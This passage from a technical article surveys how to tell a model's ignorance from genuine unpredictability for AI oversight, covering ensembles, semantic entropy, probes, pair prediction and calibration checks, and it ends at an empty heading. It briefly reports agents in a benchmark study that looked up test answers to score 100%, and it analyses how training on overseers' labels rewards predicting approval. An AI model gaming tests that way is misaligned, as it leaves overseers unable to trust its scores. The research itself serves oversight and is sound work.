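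However, "close to zero" goes further than the list does. Another property on the list is that ignorance must not fall when a belief spreads outwards without changing its average. The split belief is such a spread of the know-nothing belief, made by replacing each chance x with 1 in a fraction x of cases and with 0 in the rest. If both properties hold, the two learners must tie for maximum ignorance.

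Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, defends mutual information as a measure of how much further data could reduce a prediction's uncertainty, provided that training treats new data in a roughly Bayesian way. That is close to what an overseer wants to know. The program either has the bug or lacks it, so the overseer is split between two definite answers, and learning a single fact could remove a full bit of uncertainty. The number of surviving candidates is a better guide to how long an investigation might take.

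Wimmer and colleagues also criticize the other half of the formula, and this criticism does bear on oversight. The average entropy of the members is only the learner's current guess at how unpredictable the outcome is, and it may be too high or too low. If every member assigns 50% to the program's outcome because none of them can follow the program, the formula gives a full bit of unpredictability, even though the program's text determines the outcome.

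In practice, the estimates of ignorance and of unpredictability rank inputs in nearly the same order. The ICLR post reports tests by Mucsányi and colleagues of twelve methods, from ensembles to single networks that estimate their own uncertainty, and for every method the rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.8 and 0.999. The two estimates were also about equally good at flagging unfamiliar inputs, a task meant for the estimate of ignorance, and at predicting where human annotators would disagree, a task meant for the estimate of unpredictability.

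### Why the lowest loss goes to false certainty

Training many models is expensive, so some developers train a single model to output a probability distribution over the chance of "yes". A narrow distribution around 50% would mean that the outcome is like a fair coin toss, and a wide one would mean that the model can't tell what the chance is. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) proves that the usual ways of training such a model don't reward it for giving a width that reflects how unsure it is.

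The simplest method scores each chance in the belief against the outcome and averages the scores. With the Brier score, the result is

average score = (mean of the belief − outcome)² + variance of the belief.

Lower scores are better, so any spread in a belief only worsens its score. Suppose a learner has seen one head and one tail. A belief fixed on 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever comes next. A belief split evenly between 0.2 and 0.8 has the same mean but scores 0.34, because its variance adds 0.09. Two tosses are weak evidence about a coin's bias, yet the learner that claims to know the bias exactly gets the best score. Theorem 1 shows that complete certainty always gets the lowest loss, however small the sample, for every loss with the same convex shape, including the logarithmic loss that most classifiers use.

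Developers therefore add a bonus, weighted by λ, for keeping the belief wide. Theorems 2 and 3 show that the learner stays unsure after any amount of data if λ is too large, and is certain from the start if λ is too small. Bengs and colleagues simulated a fair coin and measured the width of the best-scoring belief on a scale from 0 (certainty) to 9.967 (complete ignorance).

| Weight λ | After 10 tosses | After 1,000 tosses | After 100,000 tosses |
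|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.1 | 7.382 | 4.869 | 1.575 |
| 1 | 9.615 | 6.430 | 3.215 |
| 10 | 9.958 | 8.190 | 4.870 |

In the three lower rows, the width shrinks as evidence comes in, as it should. But after 100,000 tosses it still ranges from 1.575 to 4.870, depending on a number the developer picked. The theorems leave open a range of weights in between, although Bengs and colleagues expect that tighter proofs would narrow it.

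These losses fail because the data show heads and tails but not how unsure anyone should have been. A proper scoring rule can reward an honest forecast of 50% because half of the tosses come up heads over many trials, but these losses have nothing similar to check the width of a belief against. An overseer who used them to score a model's stated range would train the model to stop giving a range.

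### Disagreement in larger models

Ensembles avoid this problem because their members only have to predict outcomes. But as the members get larger, their disagreement tends to shrink for reasons that may have little to do with what they have learned.

Kirsch starts with an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles. If half the models in a large pool predict 0.99 and half predict 0.01, they disagree by 0.919 bits. If the models are then paired at random and each pair's predictions are averaged, half the pairs contain one model of each kind and predict 0.5, which cuts the disagreement between pairs to 0.460 bits. With groups of four it falls to 0.205 bits, and it approaches zero as the groups grow. The individual models still disagree as much as before, but averaging within each group hides their disagreement.

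Kirsch tested this by showing pictures of house numbers to 24 image classifiers trained only on photographs of ten kinds of objects, such as cars and cats. As Kirsch divided the classifiers into larger groups, their measured ignorance about the house numbers shrank, and the AUC for telling these pictures from familiar ones slowly fell.

A single wide network might average internally in much the same way. In small networks that read handwritten digits, Kirsch found that disagreement among ten copies fell as the networks became wider, while their accuracy stayed about the same. Kirsch then extracted ten sub-networks from one wide network, and their disagreement came close to that of a full ensemble. This fits the idea that large networks contain hidden ensembles, but Kirsch says it doesn't prove it. Some evidence also points the other way, since the wider networks were slightly better at spotting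 unfamiliar images despite their lower disagreement.

None of those experiments involved language models. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) studied them in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, using 72 comparisons between public models of similar size. Some of the models differed only in their random seed, while others also differed in training data or recipe. The paper splits the avoidable error of a typical model in an ensemble into two parts. Pooling the models' predictions removes the first part, so disagreement between the models reveals it. The second part remains after pooling because the models share it, so their disagreement can't reveal it.

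Both parts shrink as models grow, but at different rates. By the exponents that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted to five families of public models, a tenfold increase in size cuts the visible part by 24% to 37% and the invisible part by 42% to 53%. "Collapse" is therefore too strong a word for language models of the sizes tested. Disagreement fades slowly and accounts for a growing share of the error that remains. (The size of that share depends on an estimate of the lowest loss any model could reach, which nobody knows exactly.)

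Disagreement is a worse measure of ignorance in ensembles that save money by sharing training between members. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also trained small models that shared part of their training before splitting off, and found that the later the split, the less the members disagreed. This is a problem for LoRA ensembles, which adjust one finished model in several slightly different ways and are popular because training a large model ten times is expensive.

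Disagreement between models with different histories can still reveal mistakes. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that, among the 5% of answers a model gave most consistently, disagreement with other models was significantly higher on wrong answers than on right ones. But models can also agree because they share a habit. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) points out that if models favour option "A" in multiple-choice tests, they will seem to know exactly those questions whose answer is "A". Across an ensemble, the resulting pattern of right and wrong answers looks just like shared knowledge and shared gaps.

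### When disagreement follows the training settings

Young gives two theorems about how far disagreement can differ from ignorance. Theorem 5 covers training that works too well. In Young's construction, a hidden coin decides the label of every foreign input, and no training example contains a foreign input. In an ensemble that accurately represented this ignorance, half the members would predict heads and half tails. If foreign labels match the hidden coin 90% of the time, the members would give probabilities of 0.9 or 0.1 and disagree by 0.531 bits, which correctly measures the ignorance.

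But if developers train each member on many versions of the problem, with the hidden coin flipped afresh each time, the prediction with the lowest loss on a foreign input is 50%. Every well-trained member gives that prediction, so their disagreement goes to zero while their ignorance stays the same. Young tested this with ensembles of eight small networks. Their disagreement fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits after 3,000 times as much training, but the true ignorance was 0.531 bits throughout. Even the early disagreement came from the networks' random starting points and had nothing to do with the hidden coin.

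Theorem 6 concerns the opposite situation, in which the data leave many solutions open. Young considers a simple linear predictor that has more adjustable weights than training examples. Some combinations of weights make no difference to any of the examples, so training never changes them and they keep their random starting values. For a new input x, the variance of the ensemble's predictions is

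α² × ‖Px‖²,

where Px is the part of x that the training examples say nothing about and α is the scale of the random starting weights, which the developer chooses. If the true weights have a typical spread τ, the correct variance is τ² × ‖Px‖². Doubling α quadruples the reported ignorance without any change in the data. In Young's test, with 60 weights and 20 examples, ensembles of 256 members matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%.

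Young concludes that ignorance appears in neither formula, which seems a little too strong for Theorem 6. The wrong factor, (α/τ)², is the same for every input, so the ensemble still ranks inputs correctly from best understood to least. A developer who knew τ could also set α to match it. An overseer could use the ranking to decide which answers to check first, but not how many to check. Theorem 5 provides no such ranking, because every member predicts 50%.

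### Questions with several right answers

Few people can afford to train a large language model several times, so most methods for these models sample several answers from a single model. The best known, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" count as one, and computes the entropy across the groups. It relies on the assumption that a model that has learned the answer will give it consistently.

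This is reasonable for "Which hormone do I lack if I have type 1 diabetes?", where only "insulin" is right. It is less reasonable for "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?", which has several good answers. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) use both examples in *The Illusion of Certainty* and prove why the methods succeed on the first kind of question and fail on the second. They compare the model's probabilities, p, with the true distribution of answers, p*. They measure unpredictability as the entropy of p* and ignorance as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p* to p, which is the extra loss, in bits, from using p instead of p*.

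If there is only one right answer, the ignorance is −log₂ of the probability the model assigns to that answer. A model that spreads its probability widely can't have put much on the right answer, so high entropy guarantees high ignorance. Low entropy doesn't guarantee low ignorance, because the model may put most of its probability on a wrong answer, but a model with a low average loss can't make that mistake often. Disagreement within an ensemble works as a measure of ignorance for the same reasons.

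Once several answers can be right, these guarantees disappear. Suppose a model assigns 50% to "yes" on a yes-or-no question. Its ignorance is zero if the true distribution is also 50–50, but 1 bit if the answer is certainly "yes". The model's probabilities are identical in both cases, so no calculation from them can tell the cases apart. The coin and the program illustrated the same problem, and Tomov and colleagues prove that it holds for any number of possible answers. Disagreement within an ensemble doesn't reliably measure ignorance either. Asked for one essential component of the fire triangle, three models might answer "heat", "fuel" and "oxygen" with complete confidence. Their disagreement would be as high as possible, even though their average would be almost exactly right. Having a model predict two answers at once provides more information, but the methods tested here use only one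 answer at a time.

To measure the effect, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known answer distributions. They estimated these distributions by counting how often each fact occurs in the English Wikipedia. For a question asking for a princess in the film *Frozen*, they counted 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna, so p* is 67% for Elsa and 33% for Anna. They did this for 468 questions from the MAQA dataset and 2,553 from AmbigQA, and used TriviaQA for questions with a single answer. The scores below, like an AUC, give the chance that a method ranks a question where the model is more ignorant above one where it is less ignorant. The ranges cover versions of three models, Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5.

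| Method | One right answer (TriviaQA) | Several (MAQA) | Several (AmbigQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Probe with two layers | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

Many methods did worse than guessing on the most ambiguous questions. The probes use the model's internal activations, which the proofs don't cover, so the evidence that probes fail comes only from the experiments.

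The proofs hold for any dataset, but the scores depend on an odd notion of ignorance. A model that answers "Elsa" 99% of the time is never wrong and would satisfy someone who asked for one princess, yet by these counts its ignorance is about 1.3 bits, because it names Anna too rarely.

### Telling apart the reasons for doubt

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) avoid this difficulty by counting any valid answer as correct. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. The first question in each set has a single answer. The second accepts several, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out so much context that the only good response is to ask what the questioner means. Human annotators checked all three questions in each set.

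Goloburda and colleagues then tested 16 methods on five models, including GPT-4.1. They discarded the answers with the highest uncertainty, up to 75% of all answers, and measured how much the quality of the rest improved. They scored each method on a scale where 0 is no better than discarding answers at random and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Single answer | Several valid answers | Single answer and unclear | All three kinds |
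|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's text | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Confidence the model states | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All 16 methods did worse when questions had several valid answers or when the set included unclear questions. Semantic density, which combines the probabilities of answers with their similarity in meaning, was the best method on single-answer questions but lost more than a third of its score. Most methods still scored well above random, so the Wikipedia counts are probably part of the reason the scores in the MAQA column above are nearly useless.

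The two complications bias the measurements in opposite directions. If a question has four equally good answers and the model knows them all, it may give each a probability of 25%. The measured uncertainty of any one answer is then 2 bits, and an overseer will wrongly suspect ignorance. Unclear questions make models look more certain than they should. The models almost never asked for clarification. They settled on one interpretation and answered it consistently, so their measured uncertainty was lower than for questions they got wrong. A single threshold can't correct both errors, because raising it to avoid flagging questions with several good answers means missing more of the unclear ones.

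How well stated confidence worked depended heavily on the model. On single-answer questions, GPT-4.1 scored 0.855 and the smallest model tested scored 0.427. GPT-4.1's score stayed high on questions with several valid answers, while Llama 3.3's fell sharply. Goloburda and colleagues did not test models that reason at length before answering, so the results may not apply to the strongest current systems.

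The usual test for an unclear question is to have a language model write several clarified versions of it, answer each version, and treat variation between the answers as a sign of ambiguity. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring ambiguity from the clarified versions alone. For "When did the series *The Office* end?", the model might write three clarifications about the American series and one about the British one. The method groups these by meaning and computes the entropy of the 75–25 split, which is 0.811 bits. An optional step asks a model how likely each reading is.

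The argument for leaving out the answers has three parts. If each reading has its own definite answer, the answers vary exactly as the readings do and add nothing. If the model knows only when the American series ended, it may give that date for both readings, which hides the ambiguity. And if the model gives different answers to two wordings of the same reading, a clear question looks ambiguous. In the last two cases, the model's ignorance affects what was supposed to be a measure of the question. Nahum and colleagues detected this effect by keeping the clarifications fixed and changing only the model that answered them. On AmbigQA, this moved the AUC for spotting ambiguous questions by as much as 0.042.

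Across three benchmarks, measuring the readings gave an average AUC of 0.633, against 0.609 for the best method that used answers. Most of the gain came from a benchmark of database queries, where one reading can have many correct answers. On AmbigQA the two approaches scored almost the same. The reduction in computation is clearer, since the model generates between 4 and 26 times fewer words and symbols. However, an AUC of 0.633 is weak evidence about any single question, and the method can't show whether a clear question has several good answers.

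The method also doesn't fully exclude the model's ignorance, because the model has to generate the readings. A model that has no information about the British series will list only the American one, and the measured ambiguity will be zero.

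## Using a better-informed predictor or a second answer as the test

Ensembles and repeated sampling do not detect ignorance that all the predictors share. A more direct test is to give the predictor information it lacks and see whether its prediction changes. Researchers have tried this with the judgement of a better-informed predictor and with a second, independent answer to the same question.

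### Where a larger model is confident

In 2024, Ahdritz and colleagues proposed using a better-informed predictor to tell ignorance from unpredictability. They ran a small and a large language model from the same family over the same text and looked for places where the small model was unsure of the next word. If the large model was confident there, they counted the small model's uncertainty as ignorance, because a better-trained predictor didn't have it. If the large model was unsure too, they counted the uncertainty as unpredictability, or something close to it. In their example, a large model should settle on "Sweden" after "Vänern is the largest lake in", but even a perfect model would spread its probability over many words after "Vänern is".

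The large model counted as "confident" when the entropy of its prediction was near zero, at most about 0.2 bits. For the main tests, Ahdritz and colleagues used Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended, because a model that has memorised a passage is confident about every word of it, including words that nobody could have predicted.

Ahdritz and colleagues then trained probes to test whether the small model's internal activations contain enough information to predict these labels without running the large model. When the small model's entropy is high, the large model's tends to be high too, so a probe could score well just by reading off the small model's entropy. To prevent this, they sorted words into narrow bands of small-model entropy, such as 2 to 3 bits, and trained a separate probe for each band, within which the small model is about equally uncertain of every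 word. They also balanced the two classes and matched them on the words that came just before, since any model is uncertain after a full stop.

The table gives the AUCs of the simplest probes, which Ahdritz and colleagues trained only on Wikipedia text in the 2-to-3-bit band. The column headings are the sizes of the small and large models in billions of parameters.

| Test text | LLaMA 7 and 30 | LLaMA 7 and 65 | Pythia 1.4 and 12 |
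|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Questions and answers (Stack Exchange) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Computer code | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Wikipedia, using only the small model's entropy | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

The paper's summary reports an AUC above 0.8 on code, but only one of these three pairings scored that high. The drop on unfamiliar text suggests that the probes rely partly on patterns in Wikipedia prose, though most of the signal carries over.

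These scores also come from an easier version of the task. Ahdritz and colleagues kept only the words for which the large model was either nearly certain or about as unsure as the small one. When they put the other words back and set the boundary between the two classes at 1 bit, accuracy for the 7 and 65 pairing fell from the high 80s to about 75%. On ordinary text, where the two classes are far from balanced, the probes raised few false alarms but missed much of the ignorance.

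The bottom row of the table shows that the activations contain information that the entropy doesn't, but the narrow bands had made the entropy nearly useless by design. So the comparison doesn't show that a probe beats plain confidence on unfiltered text, and newer studies suggest that it often doesn't. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) compared probes with the model's own output probabilities as detectors of false answers. The probabilities did better for six of the seven models with more than 410 million parameters. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) trained probes to predict where shortcuts in physics questions would mislead a model. The probes' AUC was 0.033 higher than that of a fitted entropy baseline, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.074 to 0.141, so the probes may have had no advantage.

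One newer result supports the idea that activations carry different signals for the two kinds of uncertainty. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) made models artificially ignorant, for instance by having them unlearn material, and trained probes on the resulting models. These probes improved on an ordinary probe in 11 of 12 settings, while probes trained on ambiguous questions improved on it in only 8. A difference of three settings is weak evidence, but it is in the direction one would expect if models represent ambiguity and ignorance differently.

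### Showing the model a candidate answer

Training the probes requires a larger model, but Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a test that needs only the small one. They took the small model's most likely next words and built a prompt for each, containing the text with that word added, a document separator, and the original text again. If the model lacks a fact, it should use the first copy as a source and repeat the word. If many words could plausibly come next, seeing one of them in the first copy shouldn't make the model much more certain of its prediction. The score was the lowest entropy of the model's next-word prediction across these prompts.

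They first checked that a language model can learn to behave this way. They invented questions with one-bit answers and marked each question as one of two types, fixed or random. For each fixed question, they picked an answer at random once and kept it, so a model could memorise it. For each random question, they drew a new answer every time. After training, a small model adopted the answer it was shown for fixed questions, whether or not that answer was right, and ignored it for random ones.

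On real text the signal was weaker. With LLaMA models the AUC was between 0.61 and 0.71, against 0.52 to 0.56 for entropy alone. With Pythia it was 0.53 or 0.54, no better than entropy. Leaving out the separating marker cut one LLaMA AUC from 0.68 to 0.56. A test that depends on such a detail measures how readily a particular model copies, and only indirectly what the model doesn't know.

*Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) applies a related method to programming. A model writes several programs for the same task, and each program goes back into the prompt before the model writes more. The method uses mutual information to measure how much the probabilities of the later programs depend on which program came first, and it counts heavy dependence as ignorance.

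### What the comparison leaves out

In oversight, the overseer corresponds to the small model and the model being overseen to the large one. If the overseer is unsure whether a program has a bug and the model is confident, the overseer's uncertainty counts as ignorance, and it is worth asking what the model has found. When the overseer is an automated judge, a probe on its activations could flag verdicts that a stronger model would be more confident about. Ahdritz and colleagues suggest such classifiers for supervising models that outperform people, because ordinary training on human feedback can only correct errors that people can identify. A human overseer has no activations to probe but can compare their confidence with the model's.

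This comparison counts anything the large model doesn't know as unpredictable. Ahdritz and colleagues call their "unsure" class a catch-all because it includes facts that neither model has learned. In the earlier batch of programs, comparing the overseer with the model can at best isolate the knowledge gap of 0.714 bits, and the overseer's other 0.286 bits of uncertainty count as chance. A week of testing would remove nearly three-quarters of that remaining uncertainty, but an overseer who took the model's doubt as proof that nobody could know would never order the tests.

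A larger model reduces this error but may increase another, because larger models have usually memorised more text. A model that has memorised a passage predicts its wording confidently, even where the writer could have chosen other words. If the larger model had memorised "Sweden has beautiful lakes", the test would count the small model's harmless doubt about "lakes" as ignorance.

Low entropy also doesn't mean that the large model is right, because the labels record only how concentrated its prediction is. Ahdritz and colleagues could reasonably accept this risk because they mostly used models that hadn't been fine-tuned, which tend to be well calibrated. A model trained on an overseer's verdicts may no longer be.

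The comparison also misses confident mistakes, like those in the physicists' answer keys, because it starts from questions on which the weaker party is unsure. It misses knowledge that is split between the parties too, as with the switch and the wiring diagram. Each party alone is unsure, so under the comparison this would count as chance.

Ahdritz and colleagues tried to check their labels against questions they already knew had one answer, such as "Who wrote this book?", or many, such as "Name a book by this author". They couldn't produce a diverse enough set of these questions before publication.

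### Predicting answers in pairs

A second answer can also help tell ignorance apart from unpredictability, without a larger model. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a student peeking at someone else's paper, which helps only if the student doesn't know the answer.

Pair prediction trains a model on two independent answers to each question. The model predicts the first answer from the question alone, and the second from the question and the first answer. Training rewards accurate probabilities, so the model learns to use the first answer whenever it contains information the model couldn't get from the question. The in-context test relies on a model doing this without such training.

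Let p₁(y) be the probability the model gives to y as the first answer, and p₂(y|y) the probability it gives to y as the second answer after seeing y as the first. The estimate of ignorance is

V(y) = p₁(y) × (p₂(y|y) − p₁(y)).

Suppose the model knows that a coin is fair. It gives heads a probability of 0.5, and seeing one toss land heads doesn't change that probability, so V = 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. Suppose instead that the coin is either two-headed or two-tailed, with equal chance. The model again starts at 0.5, but one head shows that the coin is two-headed, so the next toss is certain to be heads and V = 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. Johnson and colleagues prove that, if the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, V equals the average squared distance between its probability and the true probability. For the second coin, the true probability of heads is either 0 or 1. Both are 0.5 away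 from the model's prediction, so the average squared distance is 0.5² = 0.25.

They also define a confidence score, C(y) = p₁(y)/p₂(y|y), which is 1 when the first answer makes no difference.

| Coin | Heads at first | Heads after seeing heads | V | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be fair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Biased 90–10, direction unknown | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| Two-headed or two-tailed | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

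If a calibrated model puts many coins at 50% and reports a V of at most 0.0005 for each, at least 95% of them are guaranteed to have a true chance of heads between 40% and 60%. The chance that a generated answer is one the real process would never produce is also guaranteed to be at most 1 − C on average. For the third coin this limit is 50%, and the guess "heads" is impossible exactly 50% of the time.

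A single model that scores each answer twice is also practical for language models. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) observes that there is no workable way, at the scale of these models, to estimate the mutual information that ensembles are meant to measure.

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on small pictures that more than 50 people had each labelled, so the true spread of answers was nearly known. They checked whether a model's estimate of its own ignorance matched its actual squared error. The better of their two networks estimated 0.054 when its error was 0.052, while an ensemble of eight networks estimated 0.014 when its error was 0.053. They then scrambled the middle of each picture and added extra classes. The ensemble's error nearly tripled, to 0.148, but its estimate stayed at 0.014. The pair predictor estimated 0.153 when its error was 0.150.

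In another experiment, they trained a small language model to make true statements about the digits of pi. The statements varied in wording and content, so a statement could get a low probability either because the model didn't know whether it was true or because it was one of many ways to put the same thing. For the 2,506th digit, which the model hadn't learned, C was 0.094 for a statement that spelled out the digit as "seven" and 0.53 for the statement that the digit is even. These values are close to what a blind guesser should report, since about one digit in ten is a seven and half are even. However, C should never exceed 1, and on some malformed sentences it was around 10,000.

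The experiment closest to oversight used a simple game in which a player crosses a frozen lake with one unsafe patch. The expert players always knew where the patch was, while the model that learned from them could see it only half the time. Plain imitation would teach the model to cross at random when it couldn't see the patch. Johnson and colleagues gave it pairs of expert routes recorded with the patch in the same place, so one route contained clues about the other. When the patch was hidden, paths across the lake had a low C, which showed that the experts knew something the model didn't. A filter that required a C close to 1 kept only the routes around the lake.

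### Higher-order calibration

The same idea can be used to test whether any predictor's account of its own ignorance is accurate. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that reads X-rays and predicts whether a broken bone will need a cast. For many scans, it predicts a 50% chance. These scans may all be truly ambiguous, or half may clearly show that a cast is necessary and half that it isn't, but the model can't tell them apart. The model is calibrated in both cases, because half of the patients need a cast either way.

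To express the difference, a predictor has to report a distribution over probabilities. It would report "all at 50%" for the ambiguous scans and "half at 100%, half at 0%" for the mixed ones. The predictor is **higher-order calibrated** if, among all cases that get the same report, the true probabilities follow the reported distribution. Its estimate of unpredictability is then correct on average over those cases, and the rest of its uncertainty is ignorance. This is guaranteed only for the group, not for any single scan, because the model cannot distinguish between scans in the same group.

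With one label per scan, nobody can tell a group of ambiguous scans from a mix of clear ones, because both produce half "cast" and half "no cast". Two independent labels per scan make the difference easy to see, because they disagree half the time for ambiguous scans and never for the mixed group.

For intermediate cases there is a simple formula. If p is the true probability for each case in a group and m is the group's average, then

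m(1 − m) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p.

The left side is the total uncertainty. On the right, the first term is unpredictability and the second is ignorance. Two independent labels for the same case disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so half the disagreement rate gives the unpredictability. Suppose an overseer gives each case in a set a probability of 50%, and the labels disagree on 18% of the cases. The total uncertainty is 0.25, of which 0.09 is unpredictability and 0.16 is ignorance, the same split as for the coin with an unknown 90–10 bias.

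An overseer could run this check on their own grades without access to any model's internals. One of the paper's theorems implies that about 1,000 pairs are enough to estimate how often each combination of labels occurs, to within 0.1 on a scale that runs to 2, with 95% confidence. The overseer would need that many pairs for each group of cases that received the same grade.

Pairs show how widely the true probabilities vary, but not their full distribution. If half the coins in a bag land heads 20% of the time and half 80%, the average is 50% and the variance 0.09. A bag with 18% two-headed coins, 18% two-tailed and 64% fair has the same average and variance, so pairs of tosses can't distinguish the two bags. More labels per case help, but slowly. For yes-or-no questions, the error with k labels per case is at most 1/√k, so reducing it to 0.1 can take 100 labels for each case.

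Many predictors rarely give exactly the same output twice, so their outputs don't form natural groups. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) adds a little random noise to the outputs and then fits smooth curves to the pairs. The error in the estimate shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of pairs, and the paper proves that no method can do much better for predictors with this noise. The fitted curves can also correct a model that overstates or understates its ignorance.

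*Can we trust our models?* (2026) proposes a weaker standard called epistemic calibration. It requires that whenever a model reports a particular distribution over probabilities, outcomes match that distribution's average. Single labels are enough to check this, but the check covers only the average, so it can't show whether the reported spread is right, and a model that reported "all at 50%" for the mixed X-rays would pass.

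### Events that happen once

Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that paired answers aren't always available, and some events can never supply them. A patient's illness or an election has only one outcome, and nobody can run it again under the same conditions.

A second outcome from a similar patient can't replace a second outcome from the same patient. Suppose a model gives everyone in a group a 50% chance of recovery, and we pair patients at random. The two outcomes in a pair will differ half the time whether each patient's chance really is 50%, or half the patients are certain to recover and the other half certain not to. The test requires pairs that match on whatever information the model is missing, and two different patients don't match in this way. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues call this limit inherent to the task.

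For the buggy program, a second answer is easy to get but has to come from the right source. If two people each run a test that reliably triggers the fault, their results will agree, which shows that the overseer's 50% was ignorance. But if the answers come from two reviewers who find the code too hard and guess "bug" or "no bug" at random, they will disagree half the time, as two tosses of a fair coin would, and pair prediction would count the doubt as unpredictability. Pair prediction measures ignorance about how the labellers will answer, which is the same as ignorance about the program only if the labellers can find out the truth. Reviewers who share a misconception produce the opposite error, since they agree with each other and are wrong.

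Sampling both answers from a stronger model is easy, and the higher-order calibration paper suggests it for training a small model to copy a large one. But any uncertainty in the stronger model then shows up as disagreement between its samples, so the test counts that model's ignorance as genuine unpredictability. The same thing happened when Ahdritz and colleagues compared models by their entropy.

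### Current models against known probabilities

A simulation avoids these problems because its designer can calculate the true probability of every outcome. For *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) built three simulated worlds that produce short written case files. Models read the files and estimate the probability of a paper's acceptance, a company's default, or a secret leak by an AI worker.

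In the leak world, an AI worker files reports whose names include 16 random letters. Half the time, the worker secretly replaces one of these letters with a confidential one-letter tag, at a position that depends on the type of report. An auditor knows only that the tag is one of m letters. If the letter at that position is among the m, the chance of a leak is 26/(26 + m), and otherwise it is zero. With eight possible tags, a letter among them means a 76.5% chance of a leak. Learning the exact tag would change that chance to 96.3% if the letter matches and to zero if it doesn't, so most of the auditor's doubt is ignorance. The 3.7% doubt that remains after a match is the chance that an innocent random letter matched by coincidence, and nothing in the file names could remove it.

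Dai and colleagues gave 16 models 25 example cases with outcomes and measured how far their stated probabilities were from the true ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra came closest on paper acceptance, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 on leaks and defaults. More examples didn't reliably help. As the number of examples went from zero to 50, the average error on paper acceptance (Kullback–Leibler divergence, in nats) rose from 0.199 to 0.411 for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna but fell from 0.248 to 0.203 for Jev, a model built to output probabilities. Luna's estimates may have worsened because each example shows one outcome and not the probability behind it.

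The simulation also confirmed that having only a few labels per case can mislead. When Dai and colleagues fitted predictors to small sets of repeated labels, the predictors matched the distribution of those labels well but were still far from the distribution of true probabilities. More labels per case narrowed the gap.

In a further test, Dai and colleagues let AI agents write prediction programs with access to the test answers. Some of the programs looked the answers up and scored 100%, which is more than the evidence in the files could support. Their average accuracy, measured against the true probabilities, was below the best achievable. The impossible score exposed the cheating in the simulation, but with real cases, an overseer who doesn't know how much of the outcome is unpredictable can't tell such a score from skill.

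## What training on an unsure overseer's judgements rewards

When nobody can check whether a program has a bug, a developer can score a model's stated probability only against the overseer's label. Even a proper scoring rule, such as the log score, then rewards the model for predicting the label.

Let q be the probability that the overseer labels the program "buggy", and r the probability the model reports. Under the log score, the report costs −ln r if the label is "buggy" and −ln(1 − r) if it is "sound". (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) The average cost is

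−q ln r − (1 − q) ln(1 − r).

The expected loss has zero slope where q/r = (1 − q)/(1 − r), which means r = q. The report that minimizes it is therefore the probability of the label, and the truth doesn't appear in the formula.

A model might have information that makes a program 99% likely to be buggy, while half of overseers label it buggy and half label it correct. Overseers would also label a fair coin toss "heads" half the time.

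| Report | Cost against the labels, program or coin | Cost against the truth, program | Cost against the truth, coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 99% | 2.31 | 0.056 | 2.31 |

For the program, 99% scores far better than 50% against the truth, but for the coin it scores worse. Against the labels, 50% scores better in both cases, and by the same margin. Collecting a million more labels would only give a more precise estimate of q, which is 50% in both cases. Using labels in place of the truth also affects methods that train a model to state its confidence in words. *ConfTuner* (2025) proves that a model scores best under its scoring rule by stating the true chance that its answer is correct, but if an overseer's verdict stands in for correctness, the model scores best by stating the chance that the overseer will approve the answer.

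*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) gives the general relation between labels and truth. Let η be the real probability of a bug, a the chance that the overseer passes a buggy program as sound, and b the chance that the overseer flags a sound one. Then

q = (1 − a)η + b(1 − η).

If a + b = 1, this reduces to q = b, and the label carries no information about η. This happens when an overseer guesses at random (a = b = 0.5), or writes "buggy" 90% of the time without reading the code. If both error rates are 0.4, a program with η = 0.99 has q = 0.598, and a developer who knew the rates could calculate η from q. But the rates may differ from one program to the next, and estimating them usually requires some programs whose true answers are known.

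### Two impossibility theorems

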